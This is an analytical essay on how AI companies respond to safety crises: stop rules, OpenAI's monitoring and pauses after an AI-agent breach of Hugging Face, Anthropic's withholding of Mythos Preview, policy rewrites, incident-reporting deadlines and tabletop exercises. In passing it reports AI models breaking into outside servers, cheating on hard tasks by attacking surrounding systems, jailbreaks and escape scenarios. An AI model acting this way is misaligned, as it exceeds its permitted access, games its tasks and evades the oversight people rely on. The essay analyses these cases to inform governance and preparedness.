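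The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If being 99% sure of safety counts as conclusive, the teams will pause whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. That makes sense if the loss would be at least 100 times the cost of the pause, which seems likely for a test run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports experts' estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. If pausing a test costs $50,000 (an invented figure), avoiding that expense would justify a pause once the probability of danger reached a threshold between 0.3% and 1.25%, before counting any harm to Hugging Face.

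On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. If the new rule had applied and the alert had received the highest priority, they would have had half an hour. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the system to issue the alert, so the total delay could reach an hour. Agents that work at machine speed could do a lot of damage in that time. The automatic stop that OpenAI announced in November removes this delay in one important case, when a model reaches the internet during training.

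It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff had a harmless explanation for the alert and might have called it false. The rule works only if staff know beforehand that a harmless explanation for the activity does not make an alert false.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the rule more strictly than OpenAI does, reporting that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time. In OpenAI's version, someone still has to stop the run. Anyone who receives the alert may do so, so one cautious person should be enough. The published rule has no similar test for restarting a run, although the decision to restart in early July did more harm than any delay in stopping.

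OpenAI applies the monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to all use of its newer model Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing is monitored, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power the monitoring uses in total.

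### Mythos Preview: withheld without a rule

In early 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed likely to be far more capable than its earlier models. According to the model's safety assessment, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. Staff got the model on 24 February. Testing then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally and would offer it only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

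Anthropic explained in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. Two cover help with chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another covers misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, and the last covers models that could automate the work of large research teams.

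The policy did require Anthropic to assess Mythos Preview against these thresholds and to publish how the model changed the company's latest assessment of overall risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk was still low. It judged that the model could not yet automate AI research to the degree the policy describes, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It also admitted that, late in the process, it had found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

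Anthropic read its policy as allowing it to release its best model, and chose not to. This is fairly good evidence that leaders will sometimes give up revenue when no rule requires it, but poor evidence for thresholds, since Anthropic's didn't cover the danger that worried it most. A voluntary decision is also easy to reverse, because nobody has said in advance what would justify reversing it.

Two months later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The underlying ability was no less dangerous, so the release depended on the safeguards. Anthropic's chatbot passes questions about topics such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*). Defenders had also had a head start, since Anthropic had by then widened access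 to Mythos to several hundred organizations, mostly in infrastructure (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*).

*Behold Mythos!* reports that one safeguard, which made Fable give worse help with some AI research without telling users, infuriated researchers almost immediately. Anthropic quickly changed it so that the model either refuses or hands the request to a weaker model, and tells the user in both cases. Separately, a jailbreak led the US government to force Fable offline on 12 June. Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to judge the jailbreak, and a published threshold for hacking could have set a standard for the safeguards.

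### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a threshold for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for a Critical model.

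On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, met the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but the company's own post that day still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI made a firm finding two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

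| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What it paused or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | None published | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Kept its largest planned run and many Astra workloads on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run |
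| 1 September | Critical | Announced a coming release, with its hacking abilities restricted |

The threshold explains only some of the pauses. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, but told reporters that its new safeguards were not a reaction to that incident alone. It never announced a complete halt to Astra's development. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and the largest run had already restarted when OpenAI declared the model Critical.

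OpenAI can argue that it kept the promise because it had specified the necessary standards by the time it was sure about Astra, so the requirement to halt had lapsed. A critic can reply that a company should not be able to end a halt just by writing down its own standards. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the rewriting was still under way on 18 August, when Astra may already have been Critical.

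OpenAI responded sensibly to the uncertainty by tightening controls as soon as it could not rule out the danger. Further tests then confirmed the danger. Astra built an attack that escaped a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws to take full control of an operating system. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws that the testers had not asked about.

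The case for releasing Astra relied on safeguards and on signs that it behaved better than its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test recreated the conditions behind the Hugging Face breach, with very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself. Astra also failed to refuse roughly one in twelve of the hacking requests, which other filters would have had to catch.

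Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted more false alarms as one of the tradeoffs of releasing the model, which has since gone on sale as GPT-6 Astra.

### Cryptographic findings: telling the government first

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum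 computers.

Here the companies were withholding knowledge, which they cannot take back once it is out. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker privately and publish after a set period, often 90 days. A weak cipher may have no single maker who can fix it, and everyone who uses it has to switch, which can take years. There is therefore a strong case for warning governments and large operators early. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch.

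Secrecy gets less valuable over time. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third group may find them too, and might exploit them. Attackers learn from even a vague announcement that there is something to look for. But saying nothing would have left most users with no reason to hurry. Telling one government first gives it an advantage over everyone else, including the chance to exploit the weaknesses before others have repaired them.

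The joint announcement removed a common obstacle to restraint, since neither company could win attention by publishing first. But a stop rule for models gives little guidance about a discovery like this. A company could decide beforehand whom to tell about such a discovery, in what order, and on what date secrecy ends unless someone gives a reason to extend it.

### Whether companies can bind themselves

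The companies write these thresholds themselves and can rewrite them when a model gets close to one. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months of 2026. Many of the changes were harmless or made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

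Some changes to safety rules came at convenient times for the company. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" of its threshold for new biological weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May 2026.

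Both changes may have been right. Anthropic argued that the insiders mattered little to the threats the standard was meant to address, and that the literal wording would have covered any model that made scientists more productive. A badly drafted threshold should not stop a harmless model. But Anthropic decided what its threshold had meant after seeing the test results, which fixing a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent.

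The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. Before the change, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing protections.

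The remaining commitment depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for automating research if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, it promises to delay until its own are as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it makes no promise to do so if a careless rival is close behind. A company under commercial pressure is quite likely to believe that one is.

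OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also stay stricter than the other developer's. These conditions are clearer than Anthropic's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

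Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can't do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the stop rule's terms, Anthropic is arguing that *e* is small, because one company's pause prevents only a small part of the loss.

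That is a serious argument about dangers that any leading company could create, but a weak one in an acute safety crisis. If a company's own model is breaking into someone's servers, switching it off prevents that harm whatever its rivals do. The competitor clauses should therefore not affect decisions about incidents, and companies could easily say so in their policies.

Sceptics think the real reason is commercial. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite answers that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was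 binding itself "to the mast". A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that the Anthropic employees he spoke to never presented the commitment as depending on other companies.

The companies' behaviour doesn't settle whether safety or profit matters more to them. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview when no rule required it, and OpenAI says its stricter security brought great cost and delay. But a company would also lose money if criminals used a model it had released for mass hacking, so caution can be good business. Fable 5 came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, as TechCentral.ie points out, and this timing is consistent with either motive.

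A company's stop rule depends on who can undo it, just as Ulysses, tied to a mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, depended on sailors with orders not to untie him. At OpenAI, the leadership decides on changes, though the board can reverse its decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's process is stricter if an argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, because the board and the trust must then both approve the risk report.

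California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now makes it a little harder for a company to abandon a rule quietly during a crisis. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with their reasons within 30 days. But a company may still change its rule, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Anthropic owes its suppliers in a year.

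Vague wording can weaken a rule as much as rewriting it can. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. A rule such as "pause after 30 minutes" is harder to reinterpret than one that requires "sufficient" safeguards, because anyone can check the time to see whether staff obeyed it.

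### Reporting deadlines

Companies cannot change the legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, specifies how many days that allows.

| Place | Deadline for a first report |
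|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union, under the code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |

The definitions leave gaps. In California, a stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it in California. Its duty in Europe is also uncertain, because the model was a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market.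 OpenAI still told Hugging Face and the public within two days of the alert, sooner than any of these deadlines except California's 24 hours.

These deadlines run only from when the company knows about the incident, so leaders need to decide beforehand whose knowledge counts. On-call staff at OpenAI had found the agents' message board by 27 June, more than three weeks before the company began stopping its tests. If a similar discovery were reportable and the deadline ran from when an on-call engineer knew, 15 days could pass before any executive heard of it. Counting only from when an executive knows would give the company a reason to keep executives uninformed, so the safer policy is to start counting when anyone on call confirms the facts.

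Leaders also have to accept that the first report will be incomplete. Two or five days is often too short to establish what a model did, and lawyers will tend to advise waiting. A 24-hour deadline leaves no time to argue about who may sign, so a company needs a named person with permission to file before the facts are settled, and a deputy who can file overnight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes detection, investigation and external reporting.

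## What rehearsals and simulations have shown

A tabletop exercise is an easy way to find gaps in a company's crisis plan early, such as a deputy who is assigned to report incidents at night but whose password doesn't open the reporting system. Participants talk through what they would do in an invented crisis, usually in one sitting and without using real equipment. A war game adds opponents, played by other people, who make their own decisions. The best-documented AI exercises have mostly involved officials and analysts, so they are better evidence about governments than about AI companies.

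### How a tabletop exercise runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise format used by the research organization RAND. In a two-hour session, 10 to 16 players act as the US president's senior national security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They need no preparation. A facilitator chairs the meeting, and an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions before they discuss what to recommend. In a second turn, the expert brings news, usually bad, and the players have to decide again.

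At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts later search the notes for the judgements that decisions depended on and the tools or plans that the players wished they had.

Exercises can reliably expose practical gaps. If nobody at the table knows who can shut down a server, nobody will know in a real crisis either. Exercises are much worse at predicting whether leaders will have the nerve to stop a model. Players are rested, their shares are safe, and they lose nothing by stopping an imaginary model, so they probably stop it more readily than they would stop a real one.

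Participants also know that a crisis is coming, because they have come to take part in a crisis exercise. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such notice in June 2026. An exercise that opens with an emergency meeting also leaves out the earlier stage, where the staff's warning stalled.

### Racing, stopping and sharing information

| Exercise | Sessions | Whom the players represent | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
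| Intelligence Rising | 43, from 2020 to 2024 | Governments and AI developers | A contest to build transformative AI |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | 6 | The US president's advisers | A Chinese programme to overtake American AI |
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 4, from spring 2025 | The US president's advisers | A cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls |
| FlowGPT (RAND Europe and partners) | 3, reported in July 2026 | Cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals using a government-backed AI model |

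Players often raced in exercises about competition. The three lead facilitators of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, reported that races between teams were destabilising. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and good endings nearly always required cooperation between rivals. This evidence comes from the facilitators' recollections, although an independent party asked the questions. Every team also starts out seeking transformative AI, so the exercise's design accounts for some of the racing.

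In the Two Moonshots exercise, China sets out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task, within 12 months and for $200 billion. An American company then says it has built AGI first and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted to move aggressively, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedure. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise may therefore have revealed players' existing beliefs more than any effect of the crisis.

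Players were more inclined to shut systems down in the Robot Insurgency exercise. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, power and water has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents are responsible and are spreading around the world. All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. Fear of a second attack made them more willing to accept disruptive precautions.

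The participants' other choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over places such as Taiwan, but if the agents had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

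When an AI company can't tell whether a model, an employee or an outside hacker has used a stolen password, its leaders can cut off the affected server first and argue about the cause afterwards, because cutting it off is sensible in each case.

In the European exercises, officials had to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them, and they disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with close allies or more widely (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). They had no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The players in Robot Insurgency had also wanted a plan written before the crisis. But officials who agree to attend an AI exercise may be unusually keen on planning, and RAND's players can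 be expected to name something missing because RAND asks them what they lack.

### What AI companies rehearse

Smith and colleagues counted 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts among the participants in Robot Insurgency, but nobody from an AI company. RAND's wider programme has included some company people. Its researcher Rich Girven reported 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with technologists and industry leaders among the players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total so far in the hundreds. But executives who take part usually play government officials, which prepares them poorly for deciding whether to halt their own company's model.

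The companies also hold exercises themselves. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

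Curi describes the planning as mainly about handling the political backlash and educating members of Congress. This preparation is reasonable, and the companies may rehearse shutdowns separately. But executives who practise only for the aftermath of a disaster will not get better at making the decisions that might have prevented it.

### A war game that came true

In September 1964 the Pentagon held a war game, SIGMA II, to test whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. The American team gradually increased its bombing, but the team playing North Vietnam refused to give in and sent more forces south, and the Americans eventually committed ground troops. The war went much as the game had. In March 1965 the United States began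 sustained bombing of the North and landed its first combat units in the South.

Leaders may learn from a rehearsal that a plan could fail and still be willing to accept that failure. In February 1965 Bundy, one of the players, told President Johnson that the bombing might fail, and put its chance of success between 25% and 75%. He recommended it anyway because "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", partly to answer the charge that the government had not done all it could. This fits Roderick Kramer's account of Johnson's political motives.

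They also had a fair reason to discount the result, because the Americans playing the North Vietnamese were making an informed guess about how stubborn the enemy would be. One game can show that a plan might fail, but not how likely failure is. The same limit applies to an AI exercise in which the facilitator decides what the model does next. A company could get more from such an exercise by having leaders write down beforehand which result would make them change their plan.

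### Whether practice improves performance

Medicine has the best evidence on rehearsals, because hospitals rehearse emergencies that happen often enough for researchers to measure the results. A hospital in Bristol began using a mannequin to train its staff for births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. The share of babies injured in such births then fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, according to Tim Draycott and colleagues (2008). That study compared the hospital only with its own past, so other improvements may have contributed.

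Annemarie Fransen and colleagues (2017) ran a stricter test, randomly assigning 24 Dutch maternity units to receive a day of simulation training or none. The trained units had no fewer complications overall, but the odds of injury from a baby's shoulder getting stuck during birth were about half those in the untrained units (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.99). Rehearsal seems to help most with familiar emergencies that have a known remedy. At an AI company, it would probably help more with revoking a stolen password or shutting down every copy of a model than with working out what a strange new behaviour means.

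There is also good evidence for holding a review afterwards. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that people and teams who discussed their performance after a task did better by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.67). However, they were mostly doing tasks they would soon repeat, whereas a company may wait years for its next crisis.

In emergency management the evidence is weaker. Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on health emergency exercises and found that most of it measured what participants knew or how prepared they felt afterwards, and people who feel prepared may not be. Disasters are too rare and too varied for researchers to compare many organizations that had rehearsed with many that had not.

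An exercise can reveal a problem that is never fixed, as happened before the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. The public inquiry found that earlier exercises had shown that the police plan gave a single duty officer too much to do in the first hour. The force did not fix this. On the night, the duty officer was overwhelmed and did not tell the other emergency services that he had declared a possible armed terrorist attack. Firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena. An AI company has the same weakness if it makes one on-call manager responsible for containing a model, telling executives and informing outsiders.

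### Proposals for planning together

A company can rehearse its own response, but not what its rivals, its cloud provider and the government will do at the same moment. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how to respond jointly once prevention has failed. The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

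1. An independent panel writes a set of crisis scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. The registry compares the plans and points out gaps and overlaps.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Comparing plans could reveal, for example, that a company expects its cloud provider to cut off a runaway model while the provider is waiting for a court order. The authority could encourage serious plans by offering companies that plan well lighter regulation or access to public computing. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

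Mengesha expects resistance because everyone benefits from a well-coordinated response, while the company that slows down or pays for standby staff bears the cost. Vague plans also leave managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate negotiations, in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay. Knowing what other companies will do might help, but filing a plan does not prove that a company could carry it out. Somebody would also have to verify that a trigger had occurred before taking a company's bond.

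Mengesha and colleagues ask which government abilities would be useful in many different crises. They consider four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each type, they create eight scenarios by varying three features with two options each, such as whether someone intended the crisis. Raters then judge whether each ability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how well it would work and what side effects it would have.

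The scenarios vary so that companies don't prepare for only one kind of crisis. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US emergency agency once used for national planning involved terrorism, which skewed its list of what the country needed. AI companies could easily make the same mistake by rehearsing only for another sandbox escape.

In the pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules a government might adopt. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. These results are very tentative. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities themselves, each at most twice, and say they treat the rankings as provisional.

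*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews and five RAND exercises to suggest that frontier developers should keep a separate function for AI risk and formal routes for escalation. Such routes are easy to test in an exercise. In November, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the shutdown proposals become law, companies should also rehearse receiving an order to stop.

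Rival AI companies can already act together when none has to give up much. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI #197* that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, jointly urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Agreeing to slow down is harder. The heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September, but Martin thinks in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

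### A 90-minute exercise for a leadership team

The exercise below is an untested illustration that combines several problems leaders have met in real crises. It needs a facilitator, two observers and six players in their real jobs: the heads of security, research and infrastructure, the chief lawyer, the on-call manager and a junior engineer. The chief executive agrees beforehand to be unreachable. In the scenario, the company is training a model it plans to release next week.

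| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The facilitator explains the rules and gives each player a card with private information |
| 5 | A monitor reports that an agent has logged in to an internal server with a password nobody gave it. The same monitor raised two false alarms last week |
| 15 | The chief executive does not answer the phone |
| 35 | A rival announces that it will launch a comparable model tomorrow |
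| 55 | The group writes down its decision, who will carry it out, whom to tell and what would justify a restart |
| 60 | Play stops and the review begins |

Only the junior engineer learns, from their card, that the same password opens a server at another company, so the group has a small hidden profile to solve. An actual junior engineer should play this role, because a vice president playing it has nothing to fear from interrupting. The facilitator doesn't tell the engineer whether to speak.

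| Element | What it tests | What an observer records |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous alert | Whether the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe | Minutes until someone proposes a pause and until someone orders it, and the reasons given for waiting |
| Missing executive | Whether a deputy has the authority to decide, and whether the others accept it | Who takes charge, who objects, and any decision that the group puts off until the chief executive returns |
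| Junior engineer's fact | Whether the group finds out what only one person knows | When the fact comes up, whether someone asked for it, and whether the next speaker responds to it |
| Rival's launch | Whether competition changes the group's view of the danger | Each player's private estimate of the chance of serious harm, just before and just after the news |

The rival's launch is not evidence about what the agent is doing, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, though it may reasonably change the cost of a pause. In the earlier example, a $2 million pause that could prevent a $200 million loss was worthwhile above a 1% chance of danger. If the launch raises the cost of pausing to $10 million, that threshold rises to 5%. A group that put the danger at 20% should still pause. If its estimate drops to 4% after the news, it will carry on, and the observers will have seen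 it persuade itself that the danger had fallen when it had not.

Parts of the exercise can be real. The facilitator can page the deputy through the actual on-call system and ask the head of infrastructure to list every running copy of a model within 15 minutes. If possible, the facilitator should send the first alert to the on-call manager on an ordinary afternoon, without warning. Once the manager responds, the facilitator should make clear that it is a drill so that nobody halts real work by mistake.

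The facilitator decides beforehand whether the alert is genuine. It should be false in some sessions, or players will learn that the right answer is always to stop. The observers should finish their notes before they are told whether it was genuine, since a group that paused for a false alarm may still have made a good decision.

A few sessions can't show that a team has improved. Suppose the engineer's fact comes up in three of the first six sessions and, after training, in five of the next six, with a new story and a different secret each time. Even if the training had no effect, at least five of those eight successes would fall in the later six sessions about 27% of the time. The company will learn more from specific failures, such as a deputy whom nobody obeyed.

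The review takes up the last 30 minutes of the exercise. The junior engineer should speak first, before any executive has explained what went wrong. The group then picks one or two faults to fix, assigns each to a named person, and sets a date. The next exercise begins by testing whether the fixes work.
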